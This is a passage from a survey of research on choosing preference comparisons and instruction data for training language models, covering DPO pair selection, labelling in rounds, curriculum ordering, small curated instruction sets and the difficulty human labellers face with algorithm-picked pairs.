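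The argument about update sizes is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns the gap under the model in training, while Qi and colleagues measure the gap with another model. When DPO begins, the model in training is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however different the two answers are. Later the weight depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference, because $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times a difference in log-probability ratios. If that difference is 30, the weight is about 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 0.43 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Deng and colleagues found that a small $\beta$ made their wide-gap pairs more effective, so that 3,000 of them matched the full dataset of about 60,000.

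Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score prompts instead of pairs. A language model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model predicts the chance $p$ that each answer would beat each of the others. The preference variance is the average of

$$(p - 0.5)^2$$

over all the pairs. It is zero if the answers are equally good and can't exceed 0.25. A pair with scores three points apart contributes about 0.20, so the measure favours prompts to which the model gives both good and bad answers. Unlike filters that use the labelled winner, it can be calculated before anyone labels anything, so it could save labels as well as training.

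In the main experiments, the reward model also supplied the labels, pairing the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest score variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, across two models and two sets of prompts. It also beat choosing prompts by the largest score gap between any two answers, by 1 to 2 points without the length correction. A single terrible answer can create a large gap, whereas the variance depends on the scores of all the answers.

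Guo and colleagues reached 34.3% by training on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with their original labels, compared with 32.5% on the full dataset. An AI judge supplied those labels, though the paper describes them as human. The experiment didn't include a random 10% for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the choice of prompts. The paper's theory, like the argument about update sizes, fits the start of training poorly. It limits the size of the update by the variance of the implicit rewards. That variance is zero at the start of DPO, so taken literally, the theory implies that training could never begin.

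| Study | Measure | Scoring model | Pairs or prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gap in reward and implicit reward | Separate reward model and a small DPO model | Widest gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on unseen pairs | Copies of the model, trained on half the data | Lowest loss |
| Qi and colleagues | Gap in implicit reward | Finished DPO model | Smallest or most negative gaps |
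| Guo and colleagues | Variance of predicted preferences | Separate reward model | Highest variance |

### Valuable pairs and valuable labels

Most of these results are consistent if a pair can be useful for training even when its label adds little. When one answer is much better than the other, the label tells a developer little, as information theory predicts. But DPO learns from the text of both answers, so a clear contrast between them can help even if everyone knew which would win. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs from small Qwen models, it agreed with the rule that the larger model wins 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 using the rule alone, so the pairs were useful without paying for labels.

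A reward model, by contrast, has to predict which answer people prefer across many kinds of pairs, including close ones, so labels with an uncertain outcome are more useful to it. This would explain why InfoMax did slightly better than random choice for reward models but much worse for DPO, and why the small-gap pairs of Qi and colleagues helped reward models more clearly than DPO. DeltaQwen's poor result on RewardBench 2 is probably due instead to a lack of variety, since its pairs always come from the same two models.

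The best choice also depends on what the reward model is for. Double Thompson sampling did well for Dwaracherla and colleagues, who needed a reward model to pick the best of 100 answers from one small model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, it produced the second-worst reward model in the table when tested on RewardBench 2, because the benchmark's answers vary much more in quality than the excellent ones the method had selected for comparison.

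Wide gaps also require a pool that includes weak answers. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the 15 largest of their 30 models, the average gain after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The 15 smallest models gave 0.073, and the five largest combined with the five smallest gave 0.090 with a third as many answers to generate as the full pool. This may partly explain why *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no benefit from a rule that favoured large predicted gaps, since one model wrote all the candidate answers in that study.

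Answers from a single model can still differ enough in quality to matter if the model writes several for each prompt. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Training on the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.5% for a random 10% and 32.3% for all the pairs.

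A developer using DPO may get wide quality gaps most cheaply by pairing answers from strong models with answers from weak ones and paying for few labels or none. The resulting model learns to write more like the stronger models, which is useful as long as people agree on what makes an answer better. When two competent answers reflect different values, such as frankness and tact, model size doesn't predict which one people would prefer, so the developer still has to ask them.

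## Does it matter when comparisons are collected and in what order they are learned?

A developer can collect all the labels before training starts, or collect them in rounds, with labelers comparing answers from the latest version of the model each time. The developer can also sort the labeled comparisons so the model trains on the easy ones first. Collecting in rounds has helped in most tests. The benefit of sorting is less certain, partly because many methods that change the order also change how often the model trains on each example.

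### Why early labels go out of date

A reward model fitted at the start is trained only on answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Suppose those answers were 50 to 200 words long and labellers usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is true of these answers. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards higher scores, and it starts writing 1,000-word answers. People find these tedious, but no comparison in the data would lower their score. A few labels on the new answers could correct the mistake, while thousands more on the old ones might only reinforce it.

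Christiano and colleagues tested whether timing matters on robots and Atari games by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. As in their test of random queries, a program supplied the labels. The results were poor because the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Their standard method collected labels throughout training, but did so fastest at the start and halved the rate each time the length of training doubled.

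In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used repeated collection to train Anthropic's chatbots. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between very good answers. So, roughly once a week, they had crowdworkers talk to the newly trained models, added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained everything. They kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike.

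Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had about 20% more data and better training settings. A fairer test used two helpfulness datasets of the same size. One had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from the initial models. The other combined about 15,000 of these with 15,000 from models whose answers an early reward model had screened and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is unusually good evidence because people both labelled the comparisons and judged the results. But the mixture also had more varied sources, so fresh answers may not be the only reason its model did better.

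The later comparisons were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data was right on 74% of test comparisons from the initial models, 70% of those with screened answers and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. The answers had become better and harder to tell apart, so a developer who watched only accuracy on each new batch might wrongly conclude that the reward model was getting worse.

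### How much fresh answers help

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller. After one round, heavy training of a 410-million-parameter language model drove the labeller's scores for its responses below zero. After four rounds, the scores stayed positive, even when the final reward model had trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. Training it on all 4,000 worked best.

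The newest 1,000 comparisons were more useful than the first 1,000, although a developer would have to pay for the rounds in between to get them. The result doesn't measure how many labels the rounds save, because the baseline was a single round of 1,000 rather than 4,000 labels collected up front. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the previous round, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward model rarely recovered.

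DPO does not use a separate reward model that could go out of date, but its training pairs can still become outdated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote those answers. For ordinary chatbot requests, they paired the answers that a fixed reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer.

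| Version writing the answers | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 47.4 |
| Never updated | 53.2 | 38.3 | 53.7 |
| Updated every 100 steps | not tested | not tested | 58.9 |
| Updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Updated every step | 83.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

Fresh answers added 22 to 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the judge, and about 5 points in mathematics. Updating the model that generates the answers every 10 steps worked about as well as updating it every step, so labels can arrive in batches. But the chatbot runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so they would need up to 150 rounds of labelling, far more than a team of human labellers could manage. Some runs also updated DPO's reference model, which loosens the penalty for drift and may account for part of the gain.

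The gap can be much smaller. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model won 85.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on fresh answers and 81.0% when trained on a stored dataset, with the same AI judge supplying the preferences. According to the paper, fresh answers may not help if the only labels are stored human ones. A developer would then have to judge the new answers with a reward model trained on those labels, and that model could misjudge them.

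The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger reward model fitted to human preferences as a simulated labeller, and compared four procedures:

- Collect every label on the starting model's answers, then train.
- Collect 25,600 labels at a time on the latest model's answers, and retrain both the reward model and the language model from scratch after each round.
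- Update both models after every 64 labels.
- Do the same, but use the infomax rule to pick each pair from 16 answers.

The last procedure did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the first did with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes partly from picking pairs, so timing doesn't explain all of it. The training differed too, since the two procedures with constant updates trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, whereas the first used random pairs. Updating after every batch had made earlier systems collapse, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. They also project that a million labels would do as well as a billion collected up front, a 1,000-fold reduction. That projection extends the curve for up-front collection to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

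Fresh answers don't suit every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own fresh answers with stored answers from UltraFeedback, which come from many different models. The same reward model labelled both sets. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in points.

| Training round | Answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
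|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stored | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| First | Own | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| Second, after stored answers | Stored | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Second, after stored answers | Own | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |

Llama had already been through preference training and gained more from its own answers in both rounds. The version of Zephyr used here had only learned to imitate instruction data, and it gained more from stored answers at first and from its own answers afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that models need variety early in preference training and high-quality answers later. A weak model's own answers may contain too few good examples to learn from, which would also explain why Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got worse. A developer starting with such a model could use existing comparisons first and save the labelling budget for later rounds.

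### From easy to hard

Curriculum learning means training a model on easy examples before harder ones. Pattnaik and colleagues introduced an early method for preference data, Curri-DPO, in 2024. It starts with four ranked answers to each prompt and pairs the best answer with each of the others. The pair with the worst answer is easy, the pair with the third-best is medium, and the pair with the second-best is hard. The model trains on the easy pairs first, then the medium, then the hard, with the pairs shuffled within each stage.

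After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next. This lets the model move further from its starting point regardless of the order of the pairs, so a gain over ordinary DPO could come from the looser penalty for drift instead of the curriculum.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out that an easy pair for one prompt may be harder than a hard pair for another. To put all pairs on one scale, they have the untrained model answer each prompt and measure how closely its answer resembles the safe and unsafe answers in the pair:

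$$\text{margin} = \text{similarity to safe answer} - \text{similarity to unsafe answer}$$

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy. If they are 0.5 and 0.8, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard. Calculating the margin requires knowing which answer is safe, so it can be used to sort labelled comparisons but not to choose which ones to label.

Their method splits the sorted pairs into three stages and updates the reference between them, as Curri-DPO does. Within each stage, it draws training pairs from a pool that starts with the easiest and gradually grows. At time $t$ in a stage of length $T$, the pool contains the easiest share

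$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ sets the size of the pool at the start. If $c_0$ is 0.1, the pool holds the easiest 10% at first, 51% after a quarter of the stage and 71% at the halfway point.

They tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters from which others had removed the safety training. The comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and an AI judge kept only pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Compared with ordinary shuffled DPO on the same pairs, the method reduced harmful answers on unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points. It also cut the success rate of five jailbreak attacks, which try to get around safety training, by 16.5 points. Both figures are averages over three runs per model, with answers assessed by an AI judge. The method matched ordinary DPO's safety with 75% of the data.

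These gains reflect the combined effect of the order, the moving reference and the growing pool. On the test pairs, the model's preference for safe answers jumped at the start of each new stage, which is when the reference changes but also when harder pairs arrive.

### Order or hidden filtering

The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair. Easy pairs are available from the start of a stage, and hard ones only near the end. If $d$ is a pair's position in the difficulty ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and $c_0$ is close to zero, random draws from the pool give

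$$\text{exposure relative to shuffled training} \approx 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs appear about twice as often as in shuffled training, while the hardest tenth of each stage appears only about a tenth as often. The method therefore almost filters out those hard pairs, even though the total number of training steps stays the same. Since discarding hard pairs often helps DPO by itself, some of the gain may not come from the order.

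Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared sorted with shuffled DPO more directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the AI judge's ratings of the two answers, and training from easy to hard gave better results on AlpacaEval 2. The order may still have worked partly as a filter, because training usually takes smaller steps towards the end, which gives the last pairs less influence. Results improved further when they replaced DPO on the hard pairs with training the model to imitate the winning answer. This change affected 7,387 pairs in their main experiments, about 12% of the dataset. Hard pairs can therefore be useful, but this further gain again doesn't come from order alone.

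Shuffling the examples a curriculum used can separate the effect of their order from the effect of which examples were chosen. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) did this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It took three curricula that had reached their best results before getting to the hardest text, and retrained on the text used up to that point, in random order. The shuffled subsets gave better results than training on the full data in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The sorted versions did better still, which suggests that order helped too, but they had an advantage because each subset was cut off where the sorted run had peaked.

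Developers have scored the difficulty of instruction data by asking ChatGPT or by counting the units of meaning in an instruction. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) criticizes these scores because they stay fixed as the model improves.

*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tested order more strictly. It trained pretrained models on science and reasoning questions from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and in a shuffled mix with the same overall exposure to each level of difficulty. In all nine combinations of model and training budget, either the reversed order or the shuffled mix matched or beat the easy-to-hard order in average accuracy on the hardest questions. Curricula had shown clearer benefits in the paper's synthetic experiments, so pretrained models may already know enough not to need the easy examples first.

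Studies of reasoning disagree about whether training order matters. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering synthetic logic problems by difficulty, whether models learned by imitating solutions or by reinforcement. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which trained models on worked solutions, found that easy-to-hard order beat random order and that hard-to-easy order did worst. Models trained in random order often did well early but levelled off at a lower accuracy. The best results came from a schedule that adapted to the model's progress, which *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* did not test.

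## Can a small picked set of instructions replace a large one?

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model to imitate example responses to instructions. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a small, well-picked set of these examples can replace a large one. Several teams have tested picked sets against random subsets, on a larger scale than most tests of picking comparisons to label.

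### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. From Stack Exchange they chose highly rated questions and answers, and dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. They wanted varied prompts with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

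Their idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, so later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Crowdworkers compared their model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers written by DaVinci003.

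The comparison with Alpaca had no random baseline, and people wrote most of LIMA's answers while an AI model wrote Alpaca's. In a smaller but fairer test, Zhou and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with and without quality filtering. ChatGPT rated the answers about half a point higher on a six-point scale when the training examples were filtered. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve the answers further.

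These tests measured how much people or an AI judge liked the answers, not whether the answers were right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2024 study, trained one model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to new problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers more often, although many of them were wrong.

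### Letting a model choose

Picking examples by hand is slow, so *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each Alpaca answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Three people then compared 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and full datasets. The model trained on the filtered data won on 63 of 160 prompts, lost on 33 and tied on 64.

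Chen and colleagues also trained models on a random 9,000 examples, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the models trained on the filtered set. The differences on standard benchmarks were smaller. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the filtered set beat the one trained on the random set by at most 1.9 points, and by a single problem out of 164 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the model trained on the filtered set scored 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the random set and 40.9% for the full dataset.

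The filter also removed a larger share of the programming examples (88%) than of all examples (82%), and the 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in coding. Training on all 9,000 examples that passed the filter still worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000 of them.

### Random subsets catch up

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested the AlpaGasus filter and three other methods on four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. One method picked the examples with the longest answers. Another, Cherry, picked examples where seeing the instruction did little to make the answer more predictable. The third, DEITA, combined quality scores with a check for near-duplicates. Diddee and Ippolito trained LLaMA 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 picked examples and compared the results with those from three random draws of the same size.

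On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random choice consistently, and its lead was smaller with 10,000 examples than with 5,000. On one dataset, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random choice came last on MMLU but was competitive on a broader set of tests. The methods did pick useful examples, however. When Diddee and Ippolito sampled randomly from only the examples no method had picked, the results were usually worse than with any of the methods.

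Selection often cost more than it saved. Training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 on rented hardware, while selection cost $111 with Cherry and $34 with DEITA. The AlpaGasus filter cost $12.66. If training costs are proportional to the number of examples, filtering and then training on 9,000 examples would cost about $15.40, almost as much as training on all of Alpaca. A developer would save money only by reusing the selection scores for several models.

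In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two larger datasets, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples) and WildChat (over 440,000 English conversations). They used methods that don't need a stronger model to score the data, and picked 10,000 examples with each, then 50,000 in further tests. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on the picked sets and compared each result with the results from five random draws.

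Testing six methods on two models and two datasets gives 24 results for sets of 10,000 instructions. If picking made no difference, the picked set would beat all five random sets in about four of the 24 results and lose to all five about as often. By average benchmark score, the picked set beat all five in five results and lost to all five in ten. The random sets differed from each other by up to 2.4 points, so a study that compared against only one random set could easily report a gain that was due to luck.

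Lack of variety explains part of the poor results, as it did when BALD filled its batches with repeated prompts. One of the six methods picked the examples whose text the model predicted least accurately. When Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and picked from each one, this method's average score rose by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. Picking the longest examples from each cluster beat the random average by 2 to 3 points with Llama 3 but brought no clear gain with Qwen2.

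### Finding examples that resemble the task

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested pools of up to 5.8 million examples. Most methods did worse than random choice, and some got worse as the pool grew, probably because a larger pool contains more oddities with extreme scores. The best method was RDS+, a version of representation-based data similarity. It looks for examples that resemble a target task, in five steps:

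1. Collect some query examples from the task, with their answers. The team used between 8 and 500 per task.
2. Run each query and each candidate through a language model, and take the list of numbers that its last layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word).
3. Average these lists over the whole text, giving later tokens more weight.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between each candidate's average and each query's. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
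5. Go through the queries in turn, each time adding the most similar candidate not yet taken, until the budget runs out.

In a text of $L$ tokens, token $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

so the weights in a four-token text are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The model reads from left to right, so only the later tokens can reflect most of the text.

To build one dataset for several tasks, RDS+ scores each candidate for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, then picks candidates for each task in turn. Averaging the scores across tasks worked less well because similarities to the mathematics queries were generally higher, so mathematics would have dominated the dataset.

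The table shows results for Llama 2 7B trained on 326,000 of the 5.8 million examples. The random set took equal numbers from each source where possible. The curated set is the published training data for Tülu 2, an earlier model in the Tülu family.

| Benchmark | Random | Curated by people | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.5 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.8 | 22.7 | 35.2 |
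| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 45.1 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.2 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 87.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval (AI judge compares answers) | 43.2 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Average | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50.9 |

More than half of RDS+'s lead over random choice comes from mathematics. The curated set was much better on AlpacaEval, and random choice was slightly better on knowledge. The random results are averages of three runs, while the others come from one run each.

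RDS+ also had information that random choice lacked, because its queries resembled the test questions. Ivison and colleagues therefore tried queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, and the average fell only to 50.4. But when they picked 939,000 examples from another pool to train Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1 with queries that matched the tests and 67.3 with Arena Hard queries, compared with 74.7 for random choice. Picking by similarity can therefore do worse than picking at random if the queries leave out tasks the model will need to do.

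When the computation used for selection is counted, the method still beat random choice, but only when it selected large sets. The team estimated that scoring a pool takes as much computation as training on a third of it, so scoring 5.8 million examples is equivalent to training on 1.9 million, however few are kept. Selecting 326,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them therefore takes about as much computation as training on 2.3 million random ones. At roughly that size, RDS+ began to outperform random choice for the same computation. With larger sets, it beat random choice by about two points on average while using less computation. A smaller scoring model would reduce the computation needed. In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model picked examples almost as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

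*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results in a retest with smaller sets, of 500 to 10,000 examples picked from a pool of about 198,000. RDS+ was best for school mathematics, but LESS was best on three of the other four tasks. LESS compares how training on a candidate and training on a query would change the model. Random choice often did worse than these methods when the sets were small, but it caught up as they grew. On a different pool, RDS+ matched or beat LESS, so the ranking depends on the data as well as the task.

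Nayak and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the advantage of picking, under simplifying assumptions. Part of the limit shrinks as the budget grows, but another part, which depends on how much the whole pool differs from the target task, does not. This may help explain why RDS+ kept its lead with hundreds of thousands of examples. Most of its pool came from two general collections, so a random sample contained little useful for some of the tasks.

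### Style, knowledge, reasoning and safety

By 2026, many methods could pick a subset that trained a better model than the full dataset did. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), 10% subsets picked by several methods beat the full dataset on nearly every evaluation. But a random subset can also beat the full dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) tested 10,000 random examples from each of three datasets. One model scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower on average when trained on these examples than on the full datasets, while another scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher.

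How well a small set of instructions can replace a large one depends on what the model needs to learn. The following table uses results from Xia and colleagues to compare each model before instruction training, after training on 10,000 random OpenHermes examples (averaged over five draws), and after training on all one million.

| Benchmark | Llama 3: before | 10,000 | All | Qwen2: before | 10,000 | All |
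|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 19.4 | 42.6 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 36.1 | 40.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| School mathematics | 55.1 | 57.2 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.6 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

A small set of instructions is most effective for teaching a model the style and format of its answers. With Llama 3, 1% of the data gave 86% of the full dataset's improvement on IFEval. Careful selection may improve results further. *H-MSAE* (2026) describes a method that scores examples for quality and for how many different concepts they cover. Training on the 50,000 examples it picked from the 939,000 in the Tülu 3 data gave better results than training on randomly chosen examples or the full dataset, at three model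 sizes. The method's advantage over other selection methods was larger on subjective evaluations than on objective tests.

Instruction training did not add general knowledge to these models. Their MMLU scores fell slightly whether they trained on 10,000 examples or a million. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) found something similar with a 50,000-example sample of the Tülu 3 data. Training on 500 random examples gave an MMLU score of 60.9, and training on the full sample gave 62.2. The paper's method, which groups the data into as many clusters as the number of examples wanted and takes one from each, reached 62.6 with 2,500 examples. A small set is enough on this test mainly because a larger one can add little.

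Mathematics and programming can need much more data. Training Llama 3 on 10,000 random examples gave 12% of the full dataset's improvement in mathematics, while the same number gave Qwen2 slightly more improvement than the full dataset. Qwen2 was already much better at mathematics, so it probably needed examples of how to present a solution rather than how to find one. In programming, Pandia and colleagues got a score of 40.2 by training on a quarter of their sample picked for coverage, compared with 37.5 for a random quarter and 45.9 for the whole sample. Picking examples for the task helps most when the model still lacks the skill and the pool contains relevant examples, as RDS+ showed in mathematics.

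There is much less evidence on safety. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of how to answer a harmful request. The model answered safely on 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the true overall rate of safe answers could be from about 60% to 90%. Ivison and colleagues did not analyse safety, and none of their seven benchmarks tests it. The published Tülu 3 data include about 111,000 examples on refusals, jailbreaks and other safety problems, or 12% of the total. A method that selects examples for their similarity to mathematics or programming questions could drop most of these, and the loss would not show up in the benchmark average.

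### What carries over to comparisons

Variety matters for both kinds of data. Pandia and colleagues found that the trained model did better when the picked set more closely matched the mix of examples in the pool, and random sets matched it best. A developer choosing comparisons can check for variety before paying for labels, because this requires only the prompts and answers. RDS+ could also rank unlabelled comparisons by their similarity to a target task. Ranking prompts before anyone has written answers would probably work less well. In one test, RDS+ scored 46.4 with full examples and 43.2 with prompts alone, compared with 42.2 for random choice.

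Quality filters are harder to transfer to comparisons. A bad answer in instruction data teaches the model something bad, but Geng and colleagues improved a stronger model with pairs of weak answers. A filter like AlpaGasus would discard such pairs and might instead keep pairs of excellent answers, which worked poorly for DPO in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues.

LIMA's success with 1,000 examples also doesn't mean that 1,000 comparisons would be enough. Its examples contained about 750,000 tokens, most of them in answers for the model to imitate. A thousand comparison labels contain at most 1,000 bits, from which a reward model has to work out why people preferred one answer to another. One result from Diddee and Ippolito hints that judging answers takes more data than writing them in the right style. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can identify which of two answers follows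 an instruction, models trained on the full datasets clearly beat those trained on picked or random subsets, though all of them had trained only on instruction data.

Selection can save more money when people supply the labels than when it only shortens training. Cherry's selection step cost $111, seven times as much as training on all of Alpaca, but $111 would buy only 222 human labels at 50 cents each.

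## Can people judge the comparisons an algorithm picks?

Selection rules that favour uncertain outcomes give labellers the pairs that are hardest for a reward model to predict, and people may also find those pairs hard to judge. Experiments with simulated labellers don't reveal this problem. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends picking pairs with a small predicted score difference, but it used a simulated labeller and didn't account for how hard each pair would be for a person to judge.

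*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used real crowdworkers, but they sorted texts into categories rather than comparing answers. Nine or ten people labelled each of 3,000 news articles, 3,000 consumer complaints and 3,000 film plots. When a rule picked a text, the researchers used the label that one of these people, chosen at random, had already given it. The table shows how often that label was correct.

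| Texts | Picked at random | Picked for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

Each figure comes from roughly 600 picked texts, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. Guessing is right half the time in a comparison, so a drop from 71% to 66% would remove about 40% of the information in each label. An uncertain pair would have to be much more useful than a random one to make up for that loss.

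### Close answers and hidden differences

Labellers can split evenly over two answers because the answers are equally good. They can also split because one answer contains a serious error that takes a long time to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the first kind of pair as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden. The paper adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

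$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta + \beta\Delta)}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a labeller would see after careful study, $\beta$ is the attention the labeller gives to it, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring the answer shown first. A value of $\beta = 1$ can stand for full attention. If $\eta = 0$ as well, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

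If answer A is better than answer B by $\Delta = 3$ points, 95% of labellers choose it with full attention ($\beta = 1$). With a tenth of that attention, $\beta\Delta$ falls to 0.3 and only 57% choose it. Under full attention, 57% would also choose an answer that is better by only 0.3 points. More labels would give a more precise estimate of $\beta\Delta$, but they can't separate attention from quality. A standard reward model treats both pairs as near-ties, and if attention varies between pairs, it can even rank answers in the wrong order.

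The information that one label gives about the difference in quality also depends on attention:

$$\text{information} = \beta^2\, p(1-p)$$

For the hidden 3-point difference, the information is about 0.0024. A selection rule that ignores attention would calculate only $p(1-p)$ and get 0.24, which is a hundred times too high. If labellers pay no attention and have no habits, their labels split 50-50. The usual formula assigns maximum information to that split, even though the labels reveal nothing about quality.

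If one response in a pair has a serious flaw that labelers can't see, uncertainty sampling would keep choosing that pair. BALD would eventually stop choosing it, which saves labels, but the reward model would still score the responses as if the flaw made no difference.

Xing also proves a minimum number of labels for telling which answer is better. If the true difference is either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ and the chance of error must be at most $\alpha$, then

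$$n \geq \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For a 5% error rate, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. With a difference of 1 point and full attention, the minimum is therefore four labels, rounded up. At a tenth of the attention, the minimum is 324. A simple majority vote would need 11 labels in the first case and about 1,100 in the second.

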